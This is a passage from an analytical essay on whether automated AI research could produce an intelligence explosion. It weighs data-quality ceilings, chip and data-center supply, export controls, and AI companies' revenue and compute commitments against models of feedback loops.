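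Running out of text therefore mainly hinders progress from larger training runs. But Davidson accepts that much of the measured algorithmic progress may really have come from better data. He describes a "human-quality ceiling", which is roughly the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Developers can raise average data quality toward this ceiling by filtering web data and hiring experts. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models.

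Above the ceiling, AI has to create better data than any that exist. It could use a lot of compute to think about a problem and then train the next model to reach the same answer directly. It could also design tasks that are easier to check than to solve, as human experts already do. Davidson thinks both methods will work but be harder than collecting what people already know, so progress will slow when AI passes the ceiling. He adds that data in many areas have been approaching the ceiling for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

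He calls the other problem a "paradigm tax". AI learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. If AI invents a replacement, there will at first be only a few AI-written papers about it, and an AI with poor sample efficiency won't learn much from them. An AI that had matched human researchers could therefore fall behind them again on its own inventions. It would have to write many varied examples for each new method or get better at learning from a few. Either would take work that companies don't have to do today, but the tax disappears once AI can learn new methods efficiently.

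### Would an equal handicap leave the acceleration intact?

Davidson makes the same argument about the ceiling and the tax. Each makes every step harder by about the same proportion, so progress is slower overall, but later steps still take less time than earlier ones. Suppose AI would need four months to go from the human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data makes both steps 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks.

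The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same. Take the case in which r is 1.4 and the first doubling of software would take 30 days:

| Doubling of software | No handicap | Constant 50% handicap | Handicap that grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| Second | 25 days | 37 days | 48 days |
| Third | 20 days | 30 days | 51 days |
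| Fourth | 17 days | 25 days | 55 days |
| Fifth | 14 days | 20 days | 58 days |

In the last column, the handicap also makes the first doubling take 1.5 times as long, but that factor then grows by 30% with each doubling, so progress slows from the start. If each doubling would take k times as long as the one before without the handicap, and the handicap grows by a factor of g each time, progress accelerates only if k·g is below 1. Here k is 0.82, so g would have to be below about 1.22, but it is 1.3.

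The margin can be much smaller. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, an r of 1.2 and a p of 0.3, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. A handicap that grew by more than about 3.5% per doubling would stop the acceleration. Davidson's argument is therefore more robust if the feedback loop is strong than if it is weak.

The handicap might grow. Harder tasks take longer to attempt, and Erdil and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of attempts was growing fivefold a year. Checking may also get harder as AI moves further beyond what people can judge. But a more capable AI should be better at writing tasks and examples, and a more sample-efficient one would need fewer of them. Davidson leans toward a single slowdown, but mentions that data might instead become gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. Past estimates of r would then already include a growing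 handicap, and r could rise once AI had passed the ceiling. No one has measured how the resources needed to improve data change above the human level, so "roughly equal" is an assumption.

A reader of Davidson's essay raised a different objection, that keeping good research judgment in a changing field requires learning from the few results available so far. If so, acceleration may not become self-sustaining until AI is about as sample-efficient as people. The paradigm tax would then delay the start of an explosion instead of adding a fixed percentage to each step. Davidson expects AI to match human researchers overall before it matches their sample efficiency, because it can make up for slow learning with speed, knowledge and numbers.

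Davidson and Reed disagree less about what happens before an explosion. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion itself, but he concedes that they might significantly delay the automation of AI research. There are plenty of data on coding but few that demonstrate good research taste, and reinforcement learning on one kind of task still seems to bring limited improvement on others. If that continues, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job before AI can take it over.

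## How fast can chips, power and data centers be added?

Even if skeptics are right that AI progress depends on growing compute, an intelligence explosion might still happen if AI sped up the growth of compute. This argument drops the assumption of a fixed stock of chips and adds two feedback loops to the software one. In the chip design loop, AI designs better chips, so the same factories and power plants can support more AI systems doing research, which then work on the next design. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more chips, along with the factories, power plants and data centers needed to make and run them.

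Companies already gain compute both by making more chips and by making each chip more powerful. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power it shipped doubled, because each chip was also about 20% more powerful on average.

### Why the hardware loops are slower

A researcher can test a small change to a training program within hours. A new chip takes longer because, although an engineer can simulate it, a factory then has to make it. Epoch AI estimates that factories produce the logic dies, which do the computing, about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship. Even if an AI designed a perfect chip in an afternoon, the first ones would take about four months to arrive. A serious flaw in the design would restart most of that wait.

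A better manufacturing process takes longer still. TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, began high-volume production of its current generation at the end of 2025 and plans to start volume production of a later one, A14, in 2028. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that A14 would use 25–30% less power at the same speed. That would mean 33–43% more computing for the same energy, two to three years after the current generation.

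AI data centers have recently gained about that much in a single year. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. These trends imply that computing per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year. If they hold, most of the gain must come from the design of chips and systems, since manufacturing processes improve more slowly. AI can work on designs without waiting for a new factory, so the chip design loop could run faster than TSMC's schedule suggests.

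The chip production loop needs physical work, much of it outside the AI companies. Someone has to build the clean rooms, and make and install the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Robots could eventually do more of this work, but companies would first have to build them and teach them the jobs. Tom Reed's point about recording TSMC's employees matters most here.

Neither loop is close to a physical limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient with the current kind of technology. The ultimate limit for ordinary computing is Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At that limit, one joule can erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. If one arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a chip could do 3 × 10^19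 operations per joule, roughly three million times as many as today.

They also estimated that energy captured on Earth could power 300,000 times as many AI chips. They thought the chips' share of the world's electricity, then 0.1–0.3%, could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power could multiply the total supply another 3,000 times. AI has since used some of that room and now draws tens of gigawatts, or very roughly 1% of the world's electricity. They call the estimates rough, but the limits would have to be far lower to matter soon. At growth of 1.4-fold a year, even the 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

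### How fast hardware is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes a surge in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, when the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year. Since 2024, these additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, Epoch AI reported in October. If that continues, growth in total capacity will also settle at about 2.5-fold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

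The leading developers have grown faster than this by getting a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025 and, with more efficient chips, increased its computing power about fourfold a year. Chips are also improving faster at some kinds of work than at others. Over the past year, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a standard measure, grew 2.6-fold. A company buying a fixed number of chips could therefore run more automated researchers than the growth in arithmetic capacity implies, though its training capacity wouldn't grow as much.

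This growth comes from customers spending more and manufacturers responding, so it isn't evidence that the hardware loops have started. Steady growth of 2.5-fold a year isn't acceleration either. But it weakens arguments that treat hardware as fixed. A constraint that would stop progress at today's capacity may only delay it if capacity is 15 times larger in three years.

### Factories that take years to build

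It may seem odd that capacity can grow so quickly when factories take so long to build. SemiWiki, a trade site, quotes Wei as saying that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". Other parts of the supply chain respond much faster:

| What a company wants more of | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Chips of an existing design, from a factory with spare capacity | 4 months |
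| Computing power at a very large new data center | Less than 2 years |
| A better manufacturing process | 2–3 years between generations |
| Output from a new chip factory | 3–5 years to reach full production |

Building new chip factories is the slowest step, but it hasn't set the pace so far because AI chips started with a small share of existing factories' output. An AI chip needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. In 2025, the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of that memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic production. Most of the remaining logic production went into phones, personal computers and other products. When AI companies wanted more logic dies, they could outbid phone makers instead of waiting for a new factory.

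Packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its monthly packaging capacity about fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, and the shortage eased. Memory then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of three suppliers, and for the lithography machines to equip them. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become more of a constraint over the next few years.

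TSMC's plans fit that forecast. The company doesn't usually add capacity to a manufacturing process after reaching its target, but it is now adding more for its 3-nanometer process because of AI. A new factory in Taiwan should start volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the second half, and one in Japan in 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting older equipment and trying to get more output from existing factories. Wei said in April that supply was still "very tight". According to TrendForce, a market research firm, he also expected this year's capital spending to add little to output in 2026 and only marginally to it in 2027.

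AI chip makers can't gain production capacity by outbidding phone makers indefinitely. If AI chips went from 12% of advanced logic production to all of it, their supply would rise about eightfold, and after that it could grow only as fast as factory output. TSMC's capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and the company expects to reach the top of its planned range of $52–56 billion in 2026, which would be growth of about 37% a year. If factory output grew at the same rate and chips kept getting 1.4 times as efficient every year, AI computing capacity would grow about 1.9-fold a year. This estimate is crude, since newer factories cost more and TSMC expects to raise its spending sharply from 2028. But it suggests that hardware growth is more likely to slow than to accelerate over the next few years, unless AI changes how quickly companies can build.

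### Data centers and their power supply

Data centers are the more flexible part of the system. Developers take less than two years to turn empty land into a working site, even for the largest projects, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Some have been much quicker. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee went from no computing power at the end of February 2025 to the computing power of 280,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by mid-October. Developers in enough of a hurry can evidently shorten lead times, which is a reason not to treat today's as fixed. Lead times for chip factories are harder to shorten, because much of the wait comes after construction, while engineers work to raise output.

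Plans for the next few years don't show acceleration either. In May 2026, the largest site had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s. Meta plans to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028, which would be the record among the sites in Epoch AI's June list. That implies a doubling time of about eight months, slightly longer than the recent seven months. An H100 uses 700 watts, so chips of the same efficiency would need about 2.6 gigawatts before cooling. That is comparable to the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. Newer chips will need less, but the developer still has to secure a very large power supply in one place.

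An AI company could avoid some of the limits on power and local construction by spreading its work over several sites. Experiments and automated researchers don't all need to run in the same building, whereas a single large training run is easier with chips close together. These limits therefore constrain research less than they constrain the size of the largest training run, while the supply of chips constrains both.

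### How weak loops can add up to a strong one

The lead times affect how fast the hardware feedback loops run, but whether the loops can sustain an acceleration depends on their combined strength. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more automated software researchers. There is also an economic loop, because a more productive economy can fund more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to research.

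Cunningham and colleagues build on this model by combining the loops. For each loop, they multiply the elasticities, which measure how much each step responds to the one before. They then add the products and compare the total with 1.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the sum matters. Suppose the total amount of AI research doubles. With enough time, this leads to another 0.7 doublings of software efficiency, 0.2 doublings of chip quality and 0.2 doublings in the number of chips, because companies reinvest what they earn. The amount of AI research a company can do is proportional to all three multiplied together, so the doublings add up:

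| Loops in operation | Response to one doubling of research | Eventual growth in research, including the first doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 0.7 doublings | 10-fold |
| Software and chip design | 0.9 doublings | About 1,000-fold |
| Software, chip design and chip production | 1.1 doublings | No limit |

With software alone, the first doubling leads to 0.7 doublings, those lead to 0.49, and the process fades out. The same happens with software and chip design, but it takes much longer. With all three loops, each round is larger than the last. Software is the only single loop that comes near the threshold, and it still falls short. A skeptic who shows that software falls short on a fixed stock of chips has therefore ruled out only an intelligence explosion that relies on software alone.

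The hardware loops can contribute even if AI does only a little of the work. In the example, chip design contributes 0.2. That could come from AI doing 5% of chip research, if every doubling of that research eventually improved chips by four doublings (0.05 × 4 = 0.2). Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors, it reached a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, within six years.

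There are reasons to be careful with that result. Six years is enough time to build and ramp up one chip factory, or perhaps two in succession, so any forecast over that period depends on how quickly the hardware sectors can respond. Other sectors might also be harder to automate than a share of 5% suggests, if the remaining tasks limit overall output. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their conclusion, as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That condition resembles Tadepalli's for software, and skeptics can dispute it in the same way.

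The sum also doesn't measure speed. Software can respond within weeks or months, new chip designs within perhaps a year or two, and new factories only after three to five years. If software could pass the threshold only with added chip production, full automation would first bring a burst of software progress, which would then fade. Acceleration would resume only as new factories opened. Burtsev's formula caps the growth rate of a gain at ln(R)/τ, so with a reproduction number (R) of 2 and a cycle (τ) of four years, a gain can grow by no more than about 19% a year. Including hardware may therefore rescue the claim that an explosion will happen, but not the claim that it will be over in months.

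Robots and AI engineers might shorten the cycle, which would make this kind of explosion much faster. Current lead times result from a limited number of human engineers and from manufacturers' reluctance to build more than customers will buy. Nobody has tested how quickly a factory could reach full output with a thousand times as many skilled engineers. Those engineers would still have to run wafers through the line, wait for the results and adjust the machines, and extra labor can shorten that process only so far.

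### Voters and chip licenses

Governments and voters can slow construction even when companies have the money and the technology. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on restricting their construction. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centers have complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

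A local vote can stop a data center project without stopping the industry, since the developer can look for another site. Starting again could take a year or two, because the developer needs new land, permits and a new source of power. The votes would matter more if they spread to whole states or to the few regions with spare electricity. If the largest sites on Epoch AI's list of planned data centers open on schedule in 2027 and 2028, opposition has mostly moved construction to other places. If they open late, opposition may be the cause, though shortages of chips or power could also delay them.

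National governments can do more, because they can cut off a company's supply of chips wherever it builds. Earlier American export controls restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, which had been a major buyer. Chinese manufacturers haven't made up the difference. Huawei's data center in Horinger, which uses the company's own chips, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese AI companies could still use Nvidia's chips by renting time in data centers abroad.

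A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close that route. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

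This is close to a natural experiment on the skeptics' central claim. Moonshot would keep its researchers, code and existing models but lose much of its compute. If its progress then slowed sharply, that would be evidence that good ideas can't replace chips. But so far there is only a forecast, which The Business Times attributes to unnamed sources. The government may grant some licenses, and Moonshot may find other chips. A company facing new restrictions may also have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. The United States is also cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one, so a slowdown could have more than one cause.

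Release dates are also a poor measure of progress. A company that releases half as often might make each release a bigger improvement, or might switch to smaller models that need less compute.

We would learn little from even a reliable figure about how well thinking can replace experiments. In Davidson's production function with equal weights, a company's pace halves when its compute falls to a third if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, or to a quarter if the elasticity is 1. An outsider who could only estimate Moonshot's losses would struggle to tell these two cases apart, although they imply very different ceilings on research speed.

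## Can revenue pay for each more expensive generation of models?

A company that can get enough chips still has to pay for them. If each generation of models costs several times as much as the last, the bill soon exceeds what a developer's early backers can afford. The money then has to come from customers, or from investors who expect customers to pay later. On this view, AI can improve only as fast as people adopt it. Adoption takes time, because a business often has to change how it works before a better model is worth more to it. Newman's widget maker had the same problem, because its research saved too little money to pay for more research.

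Anthropic published its accounts this autumn as it prepared to sell shares to the public, so it is now easier to check whether AI companies are in that position.

### What a generation of models costs

In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the cost of chips and energy for the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise tenfold in just over two and a half years. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

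The final training run is now a small part of the bill. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the rent for one at about $2 an hour this spring. The run therefore costs at most about

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $140 million.

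Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the real figure could be a few times higher than this estimate. But Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times the estimate. The rest went to experiments, data, unreleased models and serving customers.

Serving customers also costs less than one might expect. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on it in the first half of 2026, compared with $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The research figure probably includes some costs other than compute. Compute cost $5.6 billion in total in the second quarter (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), so if both half-year figures were purely compute, the first quarter's compute would have cost $6.5 billion, more than Anthropic's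 total operating expenses for that quarter. Even so, research clearly takes most of the compute budget.

The cost of research keeps rising, much more than the cost of any one model. A company short of money could run fewer experiments and still train a new model, though the model would probably be a smaller improvement.

### Anthropic's revenue and its promises

Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast. The figures below come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, documents that Fortune (2026) described in August, and the research firm Sacra. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus the first nine months.

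| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 76% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Growth slowed sharply in the latest quarter, but it had been just as slow at the end of 2025 and then sped up again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it will probably speed up this winter too. Sacra's less encouraging estimates put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October, a pace of about 2.3-fold a year.

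The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts, and had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, whose value rose with the company's.

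Anthropic can absorb a loss of this size, since it has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The bigger concern is the roughly $895 billion it has committed to spend, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year.

That comparison makes the strain look worse than it is. The payments run over about two decades, so they average $45 billion a year, only slightly more than Anthropic already spends on compute. Revenue will probably keep growing too, and it wouldn't have to grow very fast to make a large difference:

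| Growth in revenue | Time until total revenue reaches $895 billion |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2 years |
| 30% a year | 5.7 years |
| Doubling every year | 3.3 years |
| Tripling every year | 2.5 years |

Some revenue has to go to staff and other costs. If only 60% can go to compute, roughly the share in the third quarter, covering the commitments takes 2.9 years with tripling revenue and 22 years with no growth.

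The commitments also look smaller beside the recent growth in spending. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, the company would spend $895 billion in about two and a half years, so these contracts would fall far short of covering continued growth at that rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments not included in the $895 billion.

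The main danger is that Anthropic's revenue could fall short of the costs it has already committed to. Tully counted $630 billion in seven large infrastructure deals in the first version of the filing, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. Most of its customers pay by usage and can leave with little or no notice. As of June, according to Kahn, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to be earned. A year of flat revenue would be easy to survive at first, but Anthropic would still have to pay for computers it had ordered for a much larger business.

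### OpenAI and Alphabet

OpenAI depends much more on investors. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Its expenses, including stock-based pay, were about $2.80 for every dollar of revenue. It has also signed large computing deals that make sense only if it eventually earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

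The two companies' revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google as revenue, then records the cloud companies' share as an expense. So some of Anthropic's revenue is never available for buying chips.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, can pay for AI with its search advertising profits. It planned to double its capital spending to about $180 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia and Its AI Customers See Rays of Light After Server Challenges*. That is about $45 billion a quarter, more than two and a half times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Such a company could keep building larger models for years even if they earned very little.

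But Alphabet's spending partly depends on the same customers. Cloud computing is one source of its growth, and Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. If demand for Anthropic's models fell, Google would lose business too.

### From capability to revenue to compute

The need for revenue to buy compute need not hold AI back, because a better model brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which helps produce a better model. Cunningham and colleagues describe this feedback loop for both the whole economy and a single company, and they think it is obviously already operating in AI companies.

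A company can grow through this loop without its growth getting faster. Suppose it doubles its compute and uses the same methods to train a better model. Let e be the resulting number of doublings in revenue. If e is 0.8, revenue grows 1.74-fold, so the company can increase its compute only 1.74-fold in the next round, and revenue then grows 1.56-fold. If e is 1.2, revenue grows 2.3-fold and then 2.7-fold. The loop can accelerate by itself only if e is above 1, but a weaker loop combined with better software can still contribute to an acceleration.

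In Cunningham and colleagues' model, e is the elasticity of capability with respect to compute multiplied by the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability. They found little direct evidence about the second elasticity. Anthropic's accounts give a rough estimate of e, but it depends heavily on the period. Over the past year, Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold (3.6 doublings) while its spending on compute grew about fourfold (2 doublings), which suggests an e of 1.8. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose 47% while compute costs rose about 75%, which suggests an e of 0.7.

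Neither number is a real measurement of e. The yearly figure overstates the effect of compute, because Anthropic also had better algorithms and new products. Claude Code, its programming agent, became publicly available in May 2025 and by early 2026 was earning revenue at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year, according to Anthropic (2026). The quarterly figure understates the effect, because some of the extra spending reflected the high price of short-term compute, and much of the rest paid for research that may bring in revenue later.

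Anthropic might also have grown by taking customers from OpenAI, in which case the industry would have gained little. Todd raised this possibility in the spring. He calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, but he wondered whether growth would slow again once Anthropic had caught up. It didn't in the second quarter, when the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose 75%, from about $10.4 billion to $18.3 billion. At that rate, revenue would grow more than ninefold in a year. This growth is the best evidence against the view that slow adoption already limits AI companies' income, although Anthropic's third quarter makes it less convincing.

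### What could speed up the loop or stall it

New models have to earn their money quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less (Azhar 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*). If costs grow fourfold a year, they double every six months. A generation that costs $1 billion then has to earn $2 billion, after the cost of serving customers, to pay for its successor. If it earns only $1.5 billion, investors have to provide the other $0.5 billion. At the same rate of return, the gap grows to $1 billion for the next generation and $2 billion for the one after that.

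Anthropic seems to have done better than this. In the first half of 2026, it had $13.9 billion left after paying to serve its customers. If its research costs had doubled from the previous half-year, the earlier research cost about $5 billion and brought in nearly three times that, before sales costs and other overheads. Tully reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute at the end of 2025 and about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That fell to around $1.70 in the third quarter.

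Competition could weaken the revenue loop even if models keep improving. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before. That was small next to its revenue growth of $5.4 billion, but cheaper rivals could force larger cuts. Better models may also bring in little extra revenue if they improve mainly at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets better at optimizing algorithms but little better at other valuable work. In that case, a software-only loop could continue, but the revenue loop would weaken.

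Some evidence suggests that AI adoption has a long way to go. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research that found people get much more value from chatbots than AI companies receive in revenue. The survey supports the skeptics' claim that businesses adopt AI slowly, but it also means that AI companies reached their present revenue with most of the economy barely affected, so they still have many potential customers.

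More revenue doesn't always buy proportionally more compute. One company can outbid another for chips, but the industry as a whole can't buy more than manufacturers produce. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and when the industry's revenue grows faster than that, some of the money goes into higher prices. The price of renting compute used to fall by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it had risen by 30% in the four months before he wrote. He thinks the price could go much higher, because one H100 can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, and American office workers earn about $50 an hour. High prices give manufacturers a reason to expand, but new chip factories take years to reach full output.

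Investors can make the loop faster than revenue alone would. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies have mostly paid for their growth with outside investment, so their budgets depend on what investors expect future models to earn. A company with a striking new model can therefore raise money for chips long before the model brings in customers. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in early 2026, and by October Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8–2.0 trillion. But a disappointing model could cut off funding while existing customers were still paying.

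### If growth in compute slows

The damage that a shortage of money would do depends on how much AI progress relies on growing compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked this out for METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete. They assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

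growth of time horizon = s × (1 + q) × growth of compute.

Here s is how many times the time horizon doubles each time training compute doubles. The 1 stands for the direct effect of more training compute, and q for the better algorithms that come from more experiments. Both effects shrink if compute grows more slowly, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

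The formula requires s to stay constant as models grow. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a straight line with a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they corrected for how well each model balanced its size and data. The trend flattened a little for the largest models, and two families are too few to settle the question.

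They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, whereas the existing trend pointed to 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues' dates are already outdated. They are based on a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, but since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. At the newer rate, going from eight-hour tasks to month-long ones takes about 19 months. If growth in compute halved at the start of that period, it would take 38 months.

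Whitfill and colleagues state clearly that their forecast also rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. In their main model, algorithms improve only through experimental compute, and additional thinking has no effect. The result can therefore be used to estimate how much a compute slowdown would hold back AI progress if skeptics are right about experiments, but it isn't evidence that they are right. In an appendix, they add human researchers and get the same result, provided that staff growth slows along with compute growth. That assumption is reasonable for human researchers, since the same budget pays for them and for compute.

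AI researchers might be different, because better software lets a company run more of them on the same chips. Suppose research labor and experimental compute matter equally, and q is 1. If compute growth halves but research labor keeps growing at its old rate, progress falls to about 63% of its former pace instead of 50%. Progress could speed up if AI labor grew fast enough.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat, and more work on algorithms to make up part of the difference. They also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once its time horizon reached tens of hours. Todd estimated this spring that Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of about 40 hours. If his estimate and METR's expectation about automation are both right, a slowdown in spending after 2028 would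 come too late to delay the start of that automation.

### The size of the world economy

However fast revenue grows, no company can spend more than the world produces. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Anthropic's compute spending is now running at almost $40 billion a year, and fourfold annual growth would quickly make it a large part of the total:

| Years from now | Yearly spending at fourfold growth | Share of today's world output |
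|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 billion | 0.03% |
| 1 | $160 billion | 0.1% |
| 2 | $640 billion | 0.5% |
| 3 | $2.6 trillion | 2% |
| 4 | $10 trillion | 9% |
| 5 | $41 trillion | 34% |

The figures in the last two rows are implausible for one company, and several companies are trying to grow at once. Spending can therefore keep growing at the recent pace for perhaps three more years, unless AI makes the whole economy much larger. A limit ten times higher would add only another 20 months.

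The industry's spending is already large by historical standards. Epoch AI calls the growth in American spending on servers, data center buildings and networking a meaningful component of the country's GDP. In July 2025, the investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), estimated that AI data centers' share of GDP was about a fifth of the railroads' share at their peak. He added that railroads lasted for generations, whereas data centers need new hardware often. An AI company therefore has to keep spending just to maintain the computing power it has.

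Compute would keep growing after spending leveled off because chips would still get cheaper. If prices went back to falling 30% a year, the same budget would buy about 1.4 times as much compute each year. The leading developers have recently expanded their compute about fourfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the new growth rate would be about a quarter of the old one, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model AI progress would slow by the same proportion. An intelligence explosion that began within the next few years could avoid this slowdown, either by improving software without more hardware or by increasing economic output enough to pay for more chips.

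### Could a company do without more revenue?

A software-only explosion needs no additional chips, so it doesn't need the rapid growth in spending that skeptics consider unaffordable. But a company still has to pay for the chips it already uses, which cost Anthropic almost $10 billion a quarter. Anthropic's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, its $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit would last about two years without any revenue. Tully expected the sale of shares to add another $100 billion.

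Two years would be long enough for many of the scenarios that Davidson and Houlden simulated, so a lack of money is unlikely to stop a software-only explosion once it has begun at a company as rich as Anthropic. It could still delay the start if AI can automate research only after several more generations of increasingly expensive models. OpenAI has much larger losses and would probably have less time.

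Anthropic has a strong motive to pursue recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", which Mowshowitz describes as the company's core business plan. In his reading of the filing, Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

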